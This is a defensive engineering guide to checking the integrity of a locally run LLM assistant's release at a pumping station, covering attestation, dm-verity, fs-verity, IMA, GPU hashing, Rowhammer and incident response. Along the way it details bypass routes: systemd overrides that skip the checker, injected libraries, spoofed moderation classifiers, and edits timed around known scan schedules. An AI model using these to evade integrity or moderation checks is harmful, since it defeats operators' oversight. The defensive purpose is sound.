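Attestation provides a way to read the registers reliably on a machine that may misreport them. The verifier is usually a server on the network, but a technician can carry one into the station. Before installation, head office has the station's TPM create an attestation key pair. The private key never leaves the TPM, and head office stores the public key on the technician's handheld device. Head office also starts the release on an identical PC and records the register values.

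At the station, the check has four steps:

1. The handheld generates a random code, and the technician types it into the station's computer.
2. The TPM signs the code together with a digest of the chosen registers.
3. The station displays the signed statement as a QR code, which the handheld scans.
4. The handheld verifies the signature, the random code and the digest of the registers.

The statement and its signature take up less than a kilobyte, so they fit in a QR code and nobody has to plug in a cable that could carry malware. The random code prevents the station from showing a statement it saved after an earlier, clean start. The station can't pass the request to a clean computer elsewhere either, because that computer's TPM has a different key. The verdict has to appear on the handheld, since an intruder who controls the station also controls its screen.

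When the digest differs from the expected one, the digest alone doesn't show which part of the system caused the mismatch. To find out, the technician needs the event log, which lists every digest that went into the registers. The handheld recomputes the registers from the log, confirms that they agree with the signed statement, and compares the log with head office's list to find the first entry that differs. The log doesn't need separate protection, because a falsified log would not reproduce the signed digest.

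The registers describe only the current start. If an intruder ran an altered system in July and restarted the original before the September visit, the registers would look right at that visit. The signed statement also includes the machine's restart count, so the handheld can at least show how many restarts have occurred since the last visit. A station with five restarts but only two recorded power cuts deserves a closer look.

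The measurements may end at the kernel by default. To include the release, the checking program can add the manifest's digest to another register before it launches llama.cpp. The handheld then shows whether the station started release 14 or something else. Changes to the model in memory after loading do not alter any register. Head office has to update the handhelds along with the stations, or a technician who has just installed release 14 will get an alarm from a handheld still set to check for release 13.

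### Checking a disk block by block

Secure Boot's checks end with the kernel. The kernel can then verify the much larger system image with dm-verity, which checks a read-only disk partition one block at a time. The Linux kernel documentation page *dm-verity* describes it as one part of a verified boot path, which could be as simple as starting from a known-good USB drive or CD.

Before the utility signs the system image, a tool divides the image into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a tree of digests over them. Sigstore builds a similar tree for its log, but each block of the image's tree holds many digests instead of two. The digest of the top block, called the root hash, goes into the kernel's signed options.

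#### The tree for a 4.7 GB model

The same method works for a model file. A 4-bit model with about seven billion weights often takes up 4.7 gigabytes because the usual recipes store some tensors at higher precision. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit in a block.

| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1,147,461 | 4.7 GB |
| Digests of the model's blocks | 8,965 | 36.7 MB |
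| Digests of those blocks | 71 | 291 KB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KB |

The three levels of digests take up about 37 megabytes, or 0.8% of the size of the model.

When a program reads one block of the model, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the digest in the level above. It then checks the block containing that digest against the next level, and so on through the three levels to the root hash. If someone has changed a weight, the block's digest doesn't match. If they have also changed the stored digest, the mismatch appears one level higher. To hide the change, they would have to replace the root hash, which is in a signed file.

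The kernel rarely has to check all three levels, because it caches the tree blocks it has already verified. When a program reads a file from beginning to end, the digest needed for 127 out of 128 reads is in a block the kernel has just checked. Reads at random positions are slower because each may need a different block from the lowest level of digests. The two upper levels together take up less than 300 kilobytes and usually stay in memory, so a random read typically requires one additional read instead of three.

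#### What happens when a block is wrong

By default, dm-verity makes the read fail. The operator can instead have the machine halt or restart, but restarting requires extra software to keep a permanently damaged block from causing endless restarts. dm-verity can also repair damaged blocks on a worn drive from stored correction data. It checks each repaired block against the tree, so an intruder can't use the correction data to introduce a change.

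Two other options weaken the protection. With *ignore_corruption*, the kernel gives the program the altered data despite the mismatch. The assistant would run on tampered weights, and the only sign would be a line in the system log. With *check_at_most_once*, the kernel verifies each block only the first time it reads it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this reduces the work on small machines but detects only tampering that happened while the device was offline. A station short of memory might use this option and then keep reading the same weights from disk without checking them again. The kernel's signed settings should control both options, so that nobody can add them on site.

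A dm-verity partition also reports a status, V for valid or C for corrupted. V means only that every check so far has succeeded. A partition with an altered block reports V until a program reads that block.

### Checking individual files

The release could have its own dm-verity partition, separate from the system image. This suits the pumping station, where the release only changes as a whole. Editing, adding or removing a file on that partition causes a failed read. The few editable settings, such as the site file, stay on an ordinary partition.

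Other organisations change one model at a time and need a writable disk. They can use fs-verity, a Linux feature that builds the same kind of tree for a single file, makes the file read-only and checks each block as the kernel reads it from disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, this includes files that a program maps into its memory, which is how llama.cpp normally loads a model. If a block in a mapped file doesn't match, the kernel sends llama.cpp an error signal that usually ends the program. The technician sees only that the assistant has crashed, so somebody has to read the log to distinguish a failed check from an ordinary fault.

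fs-verity protects the contents of a file, but not its name. An administrator can still delete or rename the file and put an unprotected one in its place. A trusted program must therefore compare the file's digest with a signed value before using it. The kernel supplies the digest almost immediately, whatever the size of the file.

The fs-verity digest always differs from the SHA-256 digest in the utility's sample manifest, even for an intact file, because fs-verity hashes a short record that contains the root hash, the file's size and a few settings. The manifest therefore needs an extra column for the fs-verity digests. Head office can compute them in advance, but the station has to build the hash tree after each installation, which takes one full read of the file. Copying the file to another disk or restoring it from a backup removes the protection, so the checking program should treat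 such a file as unverified.

The kernel can also check a signature attached to an fs-verity file, but the Linux kernel documentation advises using this feature with great care. The feature doesn't force any file to have fs-verity, accepts the same keys for every file, and ignores the expiry dates of certificates. A signature check in the utility's own program, which is part of the verified system image, gives more control.

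#### IMA appraisal

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a part of the Linux kernel that applies a policy to files across the system. For each file that matches a rule, it can record the digest, add it to a TPM register, or refuse access unless the file is authentic, which is called appraisal. IMA looks for a signature in a label stored with the file and verifies it when a program opens or runs the file.

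Whether IMA appraisal protects a model depends on the policy. An older edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* describes a default appraisal policy that covers all files owned by root, the administrator account. Model files often belong to the account that runs the inference program, so IMA could protect every system program and never check the weights. The policy should also explicitly require a signature. Otherwise IMA accepts a plain digest in the label, and the kernel updates that digest when somebody changes the file.

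IMA normally reads the whole file before allowing access, then caches the result until the file changes. According to *ima policy* in the current Linux kernel documentation, a rule can instead require the file's fs-verity digest and a signature format made for it. This avoids the long wait when the file is opened and also checks data read from disk later.

| | dm-verity | fs-verity | IMA appraisal |
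|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every block of a read-only partition | Files for which someone has switched it on | Files that match a rule |
| When it checks | When the kernel reads from disk | When the kernel reads from disk | When a program opens or runs a file |
| What it misses | Other partitions | A substituted file, unless a program compares the digest | Files that match no rule |
| Cost for the 4.7 GB model | A 37 MB tree | A 37 MB tree, and one full read at installation | One full read at first opening, or none with fs-verity |

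All of them depend on the kernel, so they are only useful if an earlier stage has verified the kernel.

### How long the check delays the start

Hashing the whole model at start-up is simpler than any of these mechanisms and works with every kind of disk. How long it takes depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the model. The next table uses assumed read speeds of 90 megabytes a second for a memory card and 450 for an ordinary solid-state drive.

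| | 90 MB/s | 450 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the 4.7 GB file once | 52 s | 10 s |
| Hash it, then read it again from disk to load it | 104 s | 21 s |
| Check it with dm-verity or fs-verity while loading | 53 s | 11 s |

If the machine has enough free memory, the kernel keeps the file in memory after hashing it, so loading it adds little time. Otherwise, the station has to read the whole file twice. Checking the file during loading avoids the second read but requires reading the 37-megabyte tree, which takes 0.4 seconds on the slower card.

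For the utility's model, the saving from checking block by block comes from avoiding the second read. The usual argument for this method is that a program may need only a small part of a large file. That applies to phone apps, where much of the file consists of translations that nobody on that phone will open, but hardly to the utility's model, which uses nearly all its weights for every token.

Hashing can also be the bottleneck. *Sentry* reports up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion weights, on a processor. The paper's table lists the model at 8,623 megabytes, so the slowest hash function handled about 330 megabytes a second, even on a powerful workstation. At that rate, the utility's file would take 14 seconds. SHA-256 runs faster on many recent processors because they have special instructions for it. The utility should time the full check on the station's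 hardware before deciding that it needs a faster drive or a different method.

A minute's wait for the check after a power cut is tolerable on a machine that needs 50 seconds to answer a question. If the assistant restarts often, the wait becomes a nuisance, and somebody may decide to save the last result and skip the check when the file's size and date haven't changed. But an intruder can keep the size the same and reset the date. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also points out that saved results may be out of date and that their storage becomes a target.

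### Hashing on a graphics processor

That October 2025 paper from Intel Labs proposes moving the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. GPUs can hash many blocks at once and have much faster memory than ordinary processors. The paper estimates that an ordinary processor may need several minutes to verify a 100-gigabyte model, and claims that a GPU needs only seconds.

The paper publishes no measurements to support the claim, and its estimates are hard to reconcile. It puts the time for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each at 50 to 100 hours on an ordinary processor. That is 18 to 36 seconds per model, or about a minute at most for 100 gigabytes. The paper also claims a speed of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. But it gives the link between main memory and the GPU a speed of 32 gigabytes a second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. The claimed speed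 could therefore hold only for weights already in the GPU's memory.

*Sentry*, from the same month, does include measurements. Its fastest version hashed five models 11 to 269 times faster on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, than on the processor. The 269-fold gain was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3, which is slow on ordinary processors. With SHA-256, the gains on this card were at most about 30-fold. The A100, a data-centre card, reached 52-fold for GPT2-XL. All four types of card tested produced identical digests, so one signed value would work for all of them.

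How the program hashes the weights also affects its memory use and speed. A simpler version first copied the weights into one continuous block, which took an extra 8,623 megabytes of GPU memory for GPT2-XL. The fastest version hashed them in place and needed 54 extra megabytes. Separate digests for each layer would help locate a change, but they slowed the hashing, especially for a model with 932 small layers.

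GPU hashing would not shorten startup at the pumping station, because the drive there takes 10 to 52 seconds to deliver the file and a GPU can't hash data that hasn't arrived. It makes sense for servers that load very large models from fast storage, or that check weights already in GPU memory. *Sentry* runs only on NVIDIA cards and, like gguf-hash, covers only the tensors, so the rest of the release still needs an ordinary check. It also assumes that the verifying machine is secure, so it doesn't protect against the insider with administrator rights.

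### Checking one file and loading another

Both papers aim to close the gap between checking a file and using it, during which somebody can replace the file. *Sentry* does this for the weights by hashing the copy in GPU memory that the model will use.

The Intel proposal's sample code reintroduces the gap between checking a model and loading it. Its loader reads the model file, computes the digest and closes the file, then opens the same path again to load the model into ordinary memory. Anyone who can replace the file between these two steps can have a different model loaded. The sample also marks the file as verified once it computes a digest, and checks a signature only if the caller supplies keys, so without keys it accepts any file. The paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features for future Intel hardware.

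A station can check one copy of a model and load another even without an intruder. Suppose the utility verifies the model in its release folder but runs it with Ollama, which keeps imported models in its own store. The check reads a file that Ollama never opens, so it will succeed whatever happens to the copy in the store. The same thing can happen after an update if the check still refers to the old folder.

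On a dm-verity partition, nobody can change the file between the check and the loading. With fs-verity, the checking program should open the file once, get its digest from the kernel, and have llama.cpp load that same open file. On Linux, the program can give llama.cpp a special path that refers to the open file, so substituting another file under the old name has no effect.

On a system with neither feature, the checking program can copy the release to a folder that no other account can write to, hash the copy and load the model from it. This protects against ordinary accounts and most malware, but an administrator can still write to the folder. Opening an ordinary file only once is not enough, because anyone with write access can change its contents while it is open.

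### Settings that override the signed ones

An intruder can change how the programs start without altering any file in the release. llama.cpp accepts environment variables that set the model's path, the chat template and other options, but options given on the command line take precedence. The utility's signed launch options therefore override the corresponding variables. If the launch file omits the chat template, however, an intruder could set one through a variable, and every digest in the manifest would still match.

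Linux has environment variables that make a program load additional libraries before its own. An extra library can alter the prompt, the answer or the result of a digest comparison. The checking program should launch llama.cpp with only the environment variables that the manifest lists. The checking program also has to start with a clean environment, because a library loaded into it could prevent it from restricting llama.cpp's variables.

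Someone could also bypass the check by changing how the operating system starts the assistant. On most Linux machines, systemd starts the services, and it reads additional settings from a folder that is writable on an ordinary installation. A short file in that folder can replace the command that starts the checking program with one that starts llama.cpp directly. The station would then start faster than usual, but users are unlikely to report that. Putting the whole configuration folder in the read-only system image prevents this change. The utility can make individual exceptions for the few files that usually have to change on site, such as the clock settings.

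### A chain that stops before the model

A common arrangement verifies everything except the model. The manufacturer sets up Secure Boot and a dm-verity system image, but the operator stores models on a data partition because they are large and change at different times from the system. If someone edits the chat template there, the firmware still reports that Secure Boot is on, dm-verity still reports V, and the handheld still finds the expected register values, because none of these checks covers the template.

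The utility can find where its chain ends by extending the one-byte test it used on the runner. On a spare machine, staff change one byte in the boot loader, restart, note what happens and restore the original. They repeat this with the kernel, the kernel's options, a program in the system image, the checking program, the inference program, the weights and the moderation settings. The running system won't allow changes to files on a dm-verity partition, so staff have to make those from another computer. They should then open the altered file on the spare machine so that its kernel reads the changed block.

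| Changed part | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Boot loader | The firmware reports a security error |
| Kernel or its options | The PC stops before Linux starts |
| Program in the system image | The kernel reports a failed read when the program starts |
| Weights or moderation settings | The assistant does not start, and the log names the part |

If a change produces no error, the chain stops at that point. The test is worth repeating after any firmware or operating system update, since the update can restore default settings.

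### Starting without the moderation layer

The last link is easy to overlook because every file that loads can be genuine. At many sites the moderation classifier runs as a separate service from the assistant. If the classifier's settings file is damaged, the checking program correctly refuses to start the classifier but still starts the assistant, whose own files are fine. With the error setting on "allow", this refusal leaves the station running unmoderated.

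The checking program should therefore accept or reject the release as a whole and start either everything or nothing. The same rule should apply to the services. With systemd's *Wants* setting, the assistant starts even if the moderation service has failed. *Requires* prevents this if an *After* line also makes the assistant wait for the moderation service. Even then, systemd may count the moderation service as started as soon as its process exists, several seconds before the classifier's weights have loaded. On a machine with little memory, the assistant's larger model may also use so much that the kernel kills the classifier's process.

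A short test before the assistant accepts questions covers these cases. The application sends two messages through the complete moderation path, which must allow a question about how tight the housing bolts should be and block one about how to run the pump with its safety cut-out disabled. If either result is wrong, the assistant stays closed and the technician sees a message that screening is unavailable. The test also catches a classifier that labels everything "safe", for instance because another program has taken over the classifier's local address. An intruder could write a replacement that recognises the two messages, so the application should also confirm that the process answering at that address is the one the checking program started.

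## Re-checking while the machine runs, and acting on a failed check

After a successful start, the pumping station may run for three months before anyone visits, and several things can change in that time.

| What can change | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Files on writable storage | A torque figure in a search index on an ordinary partition | Compare the files with the manifest again |
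| Settings of a running program | A moderation threshold that the program accepts over the local network | Read out the current settings, or restart the program |
| Weights in main memory or GPU memory | Another program overwrites part of the loaded model | Hash the copy in memory, or reload it |
| Saved intermediate results | A memory fault in what the model has stored about the system prompt | Hash the results when saving and reusing them |

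If the release is on a dm-verity partition, reads of any data edited on disk already fail. Periodic file scans matter most when the release is on an ordinary partition, and for the few files that must stay writable.

### How long a change lasts before a scan finds it

If a background check hashes every file in the manifest once a night, a change made at a random moment goes undetected for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. A scan every T hours detects a change after T/2 hours on average. If the intruder restores the original after d hours, where d is less than T, the chance that a scan runs while the altered file is in place is d/T. The table applies these formulas to the 4.7 GB model on a card that reads 90 megabytes a second, where a full scan takes 52 seconds.

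| Time between scans | Average delay | Chance of catching a one-hour change | Share of time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 4% | 0.06% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 17% | 0.24% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 1.4% |

The number of answers a change affects also depends on the time of the daily scan. Suppose the technicians ask 20 questions a day, evenly spread between 09:00 and 17:00. If the scan runs at 18:00, a change made at a random moment affects about 16 answers before the scan finds it. If the scan runs at 08:00, the change affects about four, because the scan finds overnight changes before anyone asks a question. The average delay before detection is 12 hours in both cases.

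These figures hold only if the intruder doesn't know the schedule. An intruder who does can install an altered index at 08:30 every morning and restore the original at 17:30, and neither scan will find it. Running the scan once a day at a random time raises the average delay from 12 to 14 hours, but it has a 37.5% chance of catching the altered index on any given day and a 96% chance within a week.

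The same problem affects attestation, because malware can enter and leave between two requests from the verifier. *ERASMUS* (2017), a design for unattended devices, addresses this by having the device measure itself on a schedule and store the results until the verifier collects them. At the station, this would shorten the unobserved period from three months to the time between two measurements. Malware must not be able to tamper with the measuring or recording, or it could write a clean record.

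Linux can also notify a program as soon as another program writes to a file. This removes the delay in detecting ordinary edits, but not writes that bypass the file system and go directly to the drive.

### Random or sequential checking

On a machine with a much larger model or a slower drive, the operator may want to spread the check out over time. Suppose the station checks 1% of the model's blocks every hour, and someone has altered a single block. There are three reasonable ways to choose which blocks to check each hour.

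| | Same order every time | A new random 1% each hour | Every block once, in a new secret order each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 50 hours | 100 hours | 58 hours |
| Chance of detection within 24 hours | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| Chance of detection within 100 hours | 100% | 63% | 83% |
| Longest possible delay | 100 hours | No limit | 200 hours |

Checking blocks in a fixed order finds a change fastest if the change stays in place. Random sampling rechecks some blocks before reaching others, so after 100 hours it still has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of having missed the altered block. However, an intruder who knows the fixed order can alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next one, 100 hours later. If each pass covers every block in a new secret order, the intruder has to guess when the next check will come, and finding a change that stays in place takes only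 eight hours longer on average.

*SMARM+* (2026) discusses a stronger opponent, malware that moves around in the memory of a small embedded device while a program is checking it. Older designs prevent this by hashing the whole memory without interruption. This could freeze the machine for 14 seconds for the utility's model, at the slowest hashing speed that *Sentry* measured. The SMARM method allows interruptions but keeps secret the order in which it hashes blocks of memory. If the malware fits in one of n blocks and moves to a new one after each block is hashed, it escapes a full pass with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for large n. Seven passes reduce this to 0.37^7, or less than one in a thousand.

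The pumping station does not need partial checks, since an hourly full scan occupies the card for less than a minute each time. However, more frequent scans produce more accidental alarms. An hourly scan reads about 41 terabytes a year. Manufacturers of ordinary hard disks commonly specify up to one unreadable sector per 10^14 bits read, which would allow for about three read errors a year with hourly scans, compared with one in seven years with nightly scans.

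### Weights that change in memory

A file scan may check a different copy of the model from the one in use. If the file is still in memory from an earlier read, the scan may hash that cached copy instead of reading the drive. If llama.cpp uses the weights directly from the mapped file, it shares the cached copy, so the scan does check the weights in use. A scan of the cached copy can miss a change made directly on the drive, while a scan that bypasses the cache to read the drive misses a change in memory. On some processors, llama.cpp also rearranges weights for speed as it loads them, and neither kind of scan covers the rearranged copy.

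In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated such a change on a small model of their own. A malicious software library altered one weight matrix in GPU memory after loading, and the model then gave an answer with a different meaning to the same question. The file on disk stayed the same. Both work for Stealthium, which sells a GPU monitoring tool, and they report that the tool traced the GPU operations back to the malicious library. They describe detecting changes to the weights as ongoing research. No independent test supports either claim so far, so an operator should treat the tool as a possible extra source of alarms.

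The library in that demonstration was itself a file on disk, so the pumping station's start-up check would have rejected it as unlisted. An operator who runs models with Python has many more packages to list, and some of them can run code as soon as Python starts.

The most direct test is to hash the weights where the model uses them. If the program has rearranged the weights, their digest won't match the file's, so the operator has to record a digest immediately after a verified load and compare later ones with it. The method in *Sentry* could do this on an NVIDIA card. *Sentry* cites a memory bandwidth above 700 gigabytes a second for modern GPUs. Reading 4.7 gigabytes at that speed takes about seven milliseconds, so the hashing determines how long the check takes.

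A scheduled restart takes less work than re-checking the model in memory. If the station restarts at 05:00 every day and reloads the model from a verified partition, a change in memory lasts 12 hours on average, and nobody has to detect it. A fixed schedule also makes the restart count more useful, because the technician knows how many restarts to expect. However, restarting erases the evidence in memory, and malware that survives on the drive can make the change again.

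### Faults in GPU memory

Memory can also change without any program writing to it. When a program accesses some memory cells extremely often, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring cells, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 while error correction was off. Flipping a single bit lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

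Flipping one bit can do so much damage to a 16-bit model because part of each weight is stored as an exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes 655, large enough to overwhelm the contributions of the weights around it. In a 4-bit model, a weight has only 16 possible values, so a flipped bit moves it by at most eight steps.

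Quantized models therefore withstand most random faults. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a language model with 125 million eight-bit weights in 500 trials, in which random faults flipped three of every 10,000 weight bits, roughly 200,000 bits in all. Most trials had little effect, but in 26 (5.2%) the model's predictions became very poor. The paper traces some of these failures to a single bit.

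The bits that do the most damage when flipped are mostly in the few values that a quantized model still stores at high precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compares two ways of choosing up to 64 bits to flip in four language models. Flipping bits chosen from the whole model reduced it to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs, compared with at least 81.5% when the bits were chosen only from the high-precision tensors. These tensors hold less than 0.04% of the models' bits. In an 8-bit model with seven billion weights, that is about three megabytes, which a background check could hash every minute. GGUF files also store a high-precision scale within each block of weights, and this check would miss those scales, so full scans would still be needed, with the quick check running between them.

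#### What error-correcting memory changes

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small faults. On the cards in question, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data, which lets the hardware correct one wrong bit and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the hardware may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

In 2025, switching on ECC was enough to stop the known attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice also covered Jetson, NVIDIA's range of small computers for edge devices. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). At such rates, two or three flips sometimes fall within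 the same 16 bytes. Across the four cards, this happened 387 times with two flips and twice with three.

With ECC on, the A6000 still had about one uncorrectable error an hour. An earlier news report, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), put the rate at one every two hours. Each error stops all work on the card until someone resets it. The team also gained administrator rights on the host computer while ECC was on. That is more serious than a damaged model, because an intruder with those rights can change every other part of the release.

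Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that related research found the RTX 3060 was also affected, and that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on those with two other types of memory.

All these attacks require the intruder to run a program on the GPU. Only the station's assistant needs the GPU, so the simplest defence is to block every other program from using it. OSG (2026), a research computing network, reports that NVIDIA currently advises combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, which restricts the parts of main memory that a device can access. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

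Operators should also watch ECC error counts and unexpected GPU resets. However, Lin and colleagues point out that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a triple flip that the hardware miscorrects may not appear in the record of replaced memory rows.

ECC is worth having even where an attack is unlikely, because it also repairs ordinary faults. But it does not protect against a program that writes new weights to memory in the normal way. The hardware computes matching extra bits for whatever the program writes, so ECC detects no error in the altered weights.

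#### Saved results

A model also keeps intermediate results, called the KV cache, for text it has already processed. If every question begins with the same system prompt, the software can process the prompt once and reuse the results. A fault in these results affects every answer that uses them, even if the weights and prompt are intact.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of cached results when the software saves it and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the software discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. This repairs the damage without interrupting the service if the weights are intact. An operator can also clear the cache between questions, but the software must then process the system prompt again each time.

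### Checking weights on every read

Even frequent scans leave time between checks. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit that checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from memory. The design treats the processor chip as trustworthy and everything outside it, including the memory and its connections, as open to tampering.

Before installation, a tool divides the weights into units of 512 four-bit weights. It changes some of their lowest bits so that each unit contains a 36-bit check value, which depends on a secret key and on the preceding units. The check therefore fails if someone moves a unit or restores an old copy of part of the model. A 128-bit tag also covers each group of 32 units.

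As the weights arrive, a guard circuit between the memory and the accelerator (the part of the chip that does the model's arithmetic) checks them in three stages:

1. A unit whose check value is right waits in a buffer.
2. When the next unit has also passed, the accelerator may use the first one.
3. When the tag for the whole group is right, the results may leave the chip. Otherwise, the chip discards them.

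This order lets the accelerator start work before the check finishes, without releasing an answer based on altered weights. The chance of altered weights entering the calculation is about one in a billion, and the guard locks the key after 64 failures. It also protects the KV cache and other intermediate results.

With the guard, reading all the weights of a half-billion-weight model took 0.41% longer, compared with 1.95% longer for a conventional design that stores its check values separately. In the slowest test the delay was 2.4%. The tags added 0.2% to the weight data, and accuracy on six standard tasks changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The guard and its buffers took up an area equal to 25% of the accelerator, which was small, with a 32 by 32 grid of arithmetic units.

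Qi and colleagues tested the circuit in simulation. An operator cannot add it to an existing computer, because it has to be on the chip beside the accelerator. The design does not address physical attacks, and a backdoored model that the operator has approved would pass the check. An altered chat template would also pass, since the guard accepts whatever the trusted chip computes from the template.

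SILK would also complicate the manifest, because embedding the check values changes the weights and the security analysis assumes that every device has its own key. With a hundred stations, the utility would have to sign digests for a hundred different weight files.

### When an administrator switches off the checker

All these checks except SILK depend on software running on the machine being checked. An intruder with administrator rights can stop the scan, change its schedule, or replace it with a program that always reports success. They can also leave the scan unchanged and give it the original files to read. If a station reports only problems, a machine with a disabled checker looks the same as a healthy one.

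The scan should record every success as well as every failure, and a missing record should count as an alarm. This exposes a check that has crashed or that someone has clumsily switched off. An intruder who controls the machine can forge the records, so guarding against such an intruder requires something they don't control.

A separate security processor has its own program and memory. It can inspect the main system while that system runs, and stopping the operating system's services doesn't stop it. The TPM in the station's PC can't do this job, because it only records and signs what other components send it. Some processors offer an isolated area instead. The measuring task in *SMARM+* can read all the memory it has to check, but other programs can't read the task's memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes running the verification inside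 a virtual machine that Intel's TDX hardware isolates from the rest of the system. Like AttestLLM, a separate processor can't protect against an administrator if it relies on the operating system to find the weights. Its software also needs signing and updating.

A watchdog is a hardware timer that restarts the machine unless it receives a signal at regular intervals. The checking program can be set to send the signal only after a successful scan. The machine then restarts if the checker crashes or freezes, but an intruder with administrator rights can send the signal themselves. A stricter watchdog accepts only a signed answer to a random number. This helps if the signing key is in separate hardware that performs its own check, but the intruder can also use a key kept in an ordinary file.

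External inspection checks the files while the station's own system is shut down, so an intruder who has altered that system can't use it to supply false data. A technician starts the station from a trusted drive, or moves the station's drive to another computer, and hashes the files. The firmware must allow booting from the trusted drive, and an encrypted disk requires a recovery key. With a visit every three months, a change goes undetected for about 45 days on average. Shutting down also erases any change that was only in memory.

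| | If an administrator stops the ordinary scan | Weights altered only in memory | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security processor | Goes on checking | Detects the change if it can find the right copy | Needs suitable hardware and more software to maintain |
| Watchdog | Restarts the machine, unless somebody forges the signal | A restart reloads the weights | Weak against an administrator |
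| External inspection | Finds changes that are still on the drive | Misses the change | Long delay between visits |

For the pumping station, external inspection gives the strongest evidence at the lowest cost. The utility can use hourly scans and a watchdog to detect faults, ordinary malware and careless mistakes sooner. A site where an insider could cause serious harm within 45 days needs the separate processor or more frequent visits.

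### What to do when a check fails

A failed check is useful only if someone has already decided what to do next. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) covers protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting them, and recovering from them. The same division works for a model release. AMI, a firmware company, explains that under the guidelines a platform is "Protected" if it resists changes but may be unable to recover fully, "Recoverable" if it can detect and repair corruption, and "Resilient" if it meets all the guidelines. By analogy, a station that scans ordinary writable files and keeps a clean copy is recoverable, and moving the release to a read-only verified partition brings the station closer to resilient.

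Control SI-7 in NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, requires organisations to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to specify in advance how they will respond. An optional enhancement has the system respond automatically, for example by shutting down or restarting. The station needs an automatic first step because nobody from head office may arrive for weeks.

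#### Stop first

When a listed file fails its check, the application should stop accepting questions, withhold any answer in progress, and tell the technician why. It should do this before anyone knows the cause, because answers from an altered release can do harm during the investigation.

If one part fails its check, the system should usually not keep running with the remaining parts. If the moderation classifier is damaged, the assistant must not answer without it, even for a few minutes. If the search index is damaged, switching off retrieval would leave the model generating torque figures from its training alone. A safer fallback is to turn off the model and let technicians use verified digital copies of the manuals, or paper ones.

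This policy allows anyone who can change one byte to disable the assistant. The utility can accept that, since the pumps run without it. An operator whose equipment depends on a model needs a simpler fallback that works without the model.

#### Save the evidence

Repairing the file destroys information about what happened. Before any restart, staff should save the list of running programs and, if they have the tools, a copy of the memory. They should also keep the altered file, the scan records, the system log and the GPU's error counts. They should save all of this to a separate drive, because writing to the affected one can overwrite deleted files that an investigator might recover. The simplest method at the station is to shut down after saving the memory, take out the whole drive, label it and send it to head office. Staff should also record both the actual time and the time on the station's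 clock, since an intruder may have changed it.

When a background check fails, the station should stop the assistant but leave the computer on, because an automatic restart would erase the memory before anyone could copy it. A watchdog may still restart a frozen machine, since it can't save anything in that state.

#### Find the cause

The three likely causes of a failed check are a hardware fault, an authorised edit and an attack. Staff can usually distinguish them by reading the file again and comparing it with the approved copy.

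| What staff find | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A second read gives the right digest, or a different wrong one | Faulty memory, cable or drive | Test the hardware and replace the faulty part |
| The drive reports errors, or a whole sector is unreadable | Worn or damaged drive | Replace the drive and restore the release |
| The new content matches a request in the change register | Authorised edit that nobody signed | Restore the approved file and put the edit in the next release |
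| A few meaningful characters differ, and nobody can explain them | Attack, or an edit that somebody won't admit to | Treat as an attack |
| A file and its entry in the manifest have both changed | Attack | Treat the whole machine as compromised |

A harmless edit also fails the comparison, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering. But an explanation given afterward shouldn't be enough to approve the altered file on the spot, or people will learn that they can skip the signature. The original file should be restored, and the edit should go through the normal approval process.

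A single flipped bit looks like a hardware fault, but an intruder could also have caused it. If the error counts and a memory test show no fault, the cause is unknown. Staff should then handle it as an attack, because a mistaken investigation takes some working time, but ignoring a real attack would leave the intruder in the station.

#### Restore and review

The clean copy must be stored where the cause of the damage couldn't have reached it. A second folder on the same drive protects against little more than a damaged sector. An intruder with administrator rights can alter both folders, and a failing drive can lose both. A write-protected drive in a locked cabinet is better. Staff must verify the copy's signature and version before using it, since a backup can also be damaged or out of date.

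If a hardware fault caused the failed check, staff only need to replace the faulty part and restore the release. If an attack caused it, they should reinstall the operating system, the checking program and the release on a new drive, because restoring only the altered file leaves the intruder's access in place. They then start the station, check it with the handheld device and send the two moderation test messages before anyone uses the assistant again.

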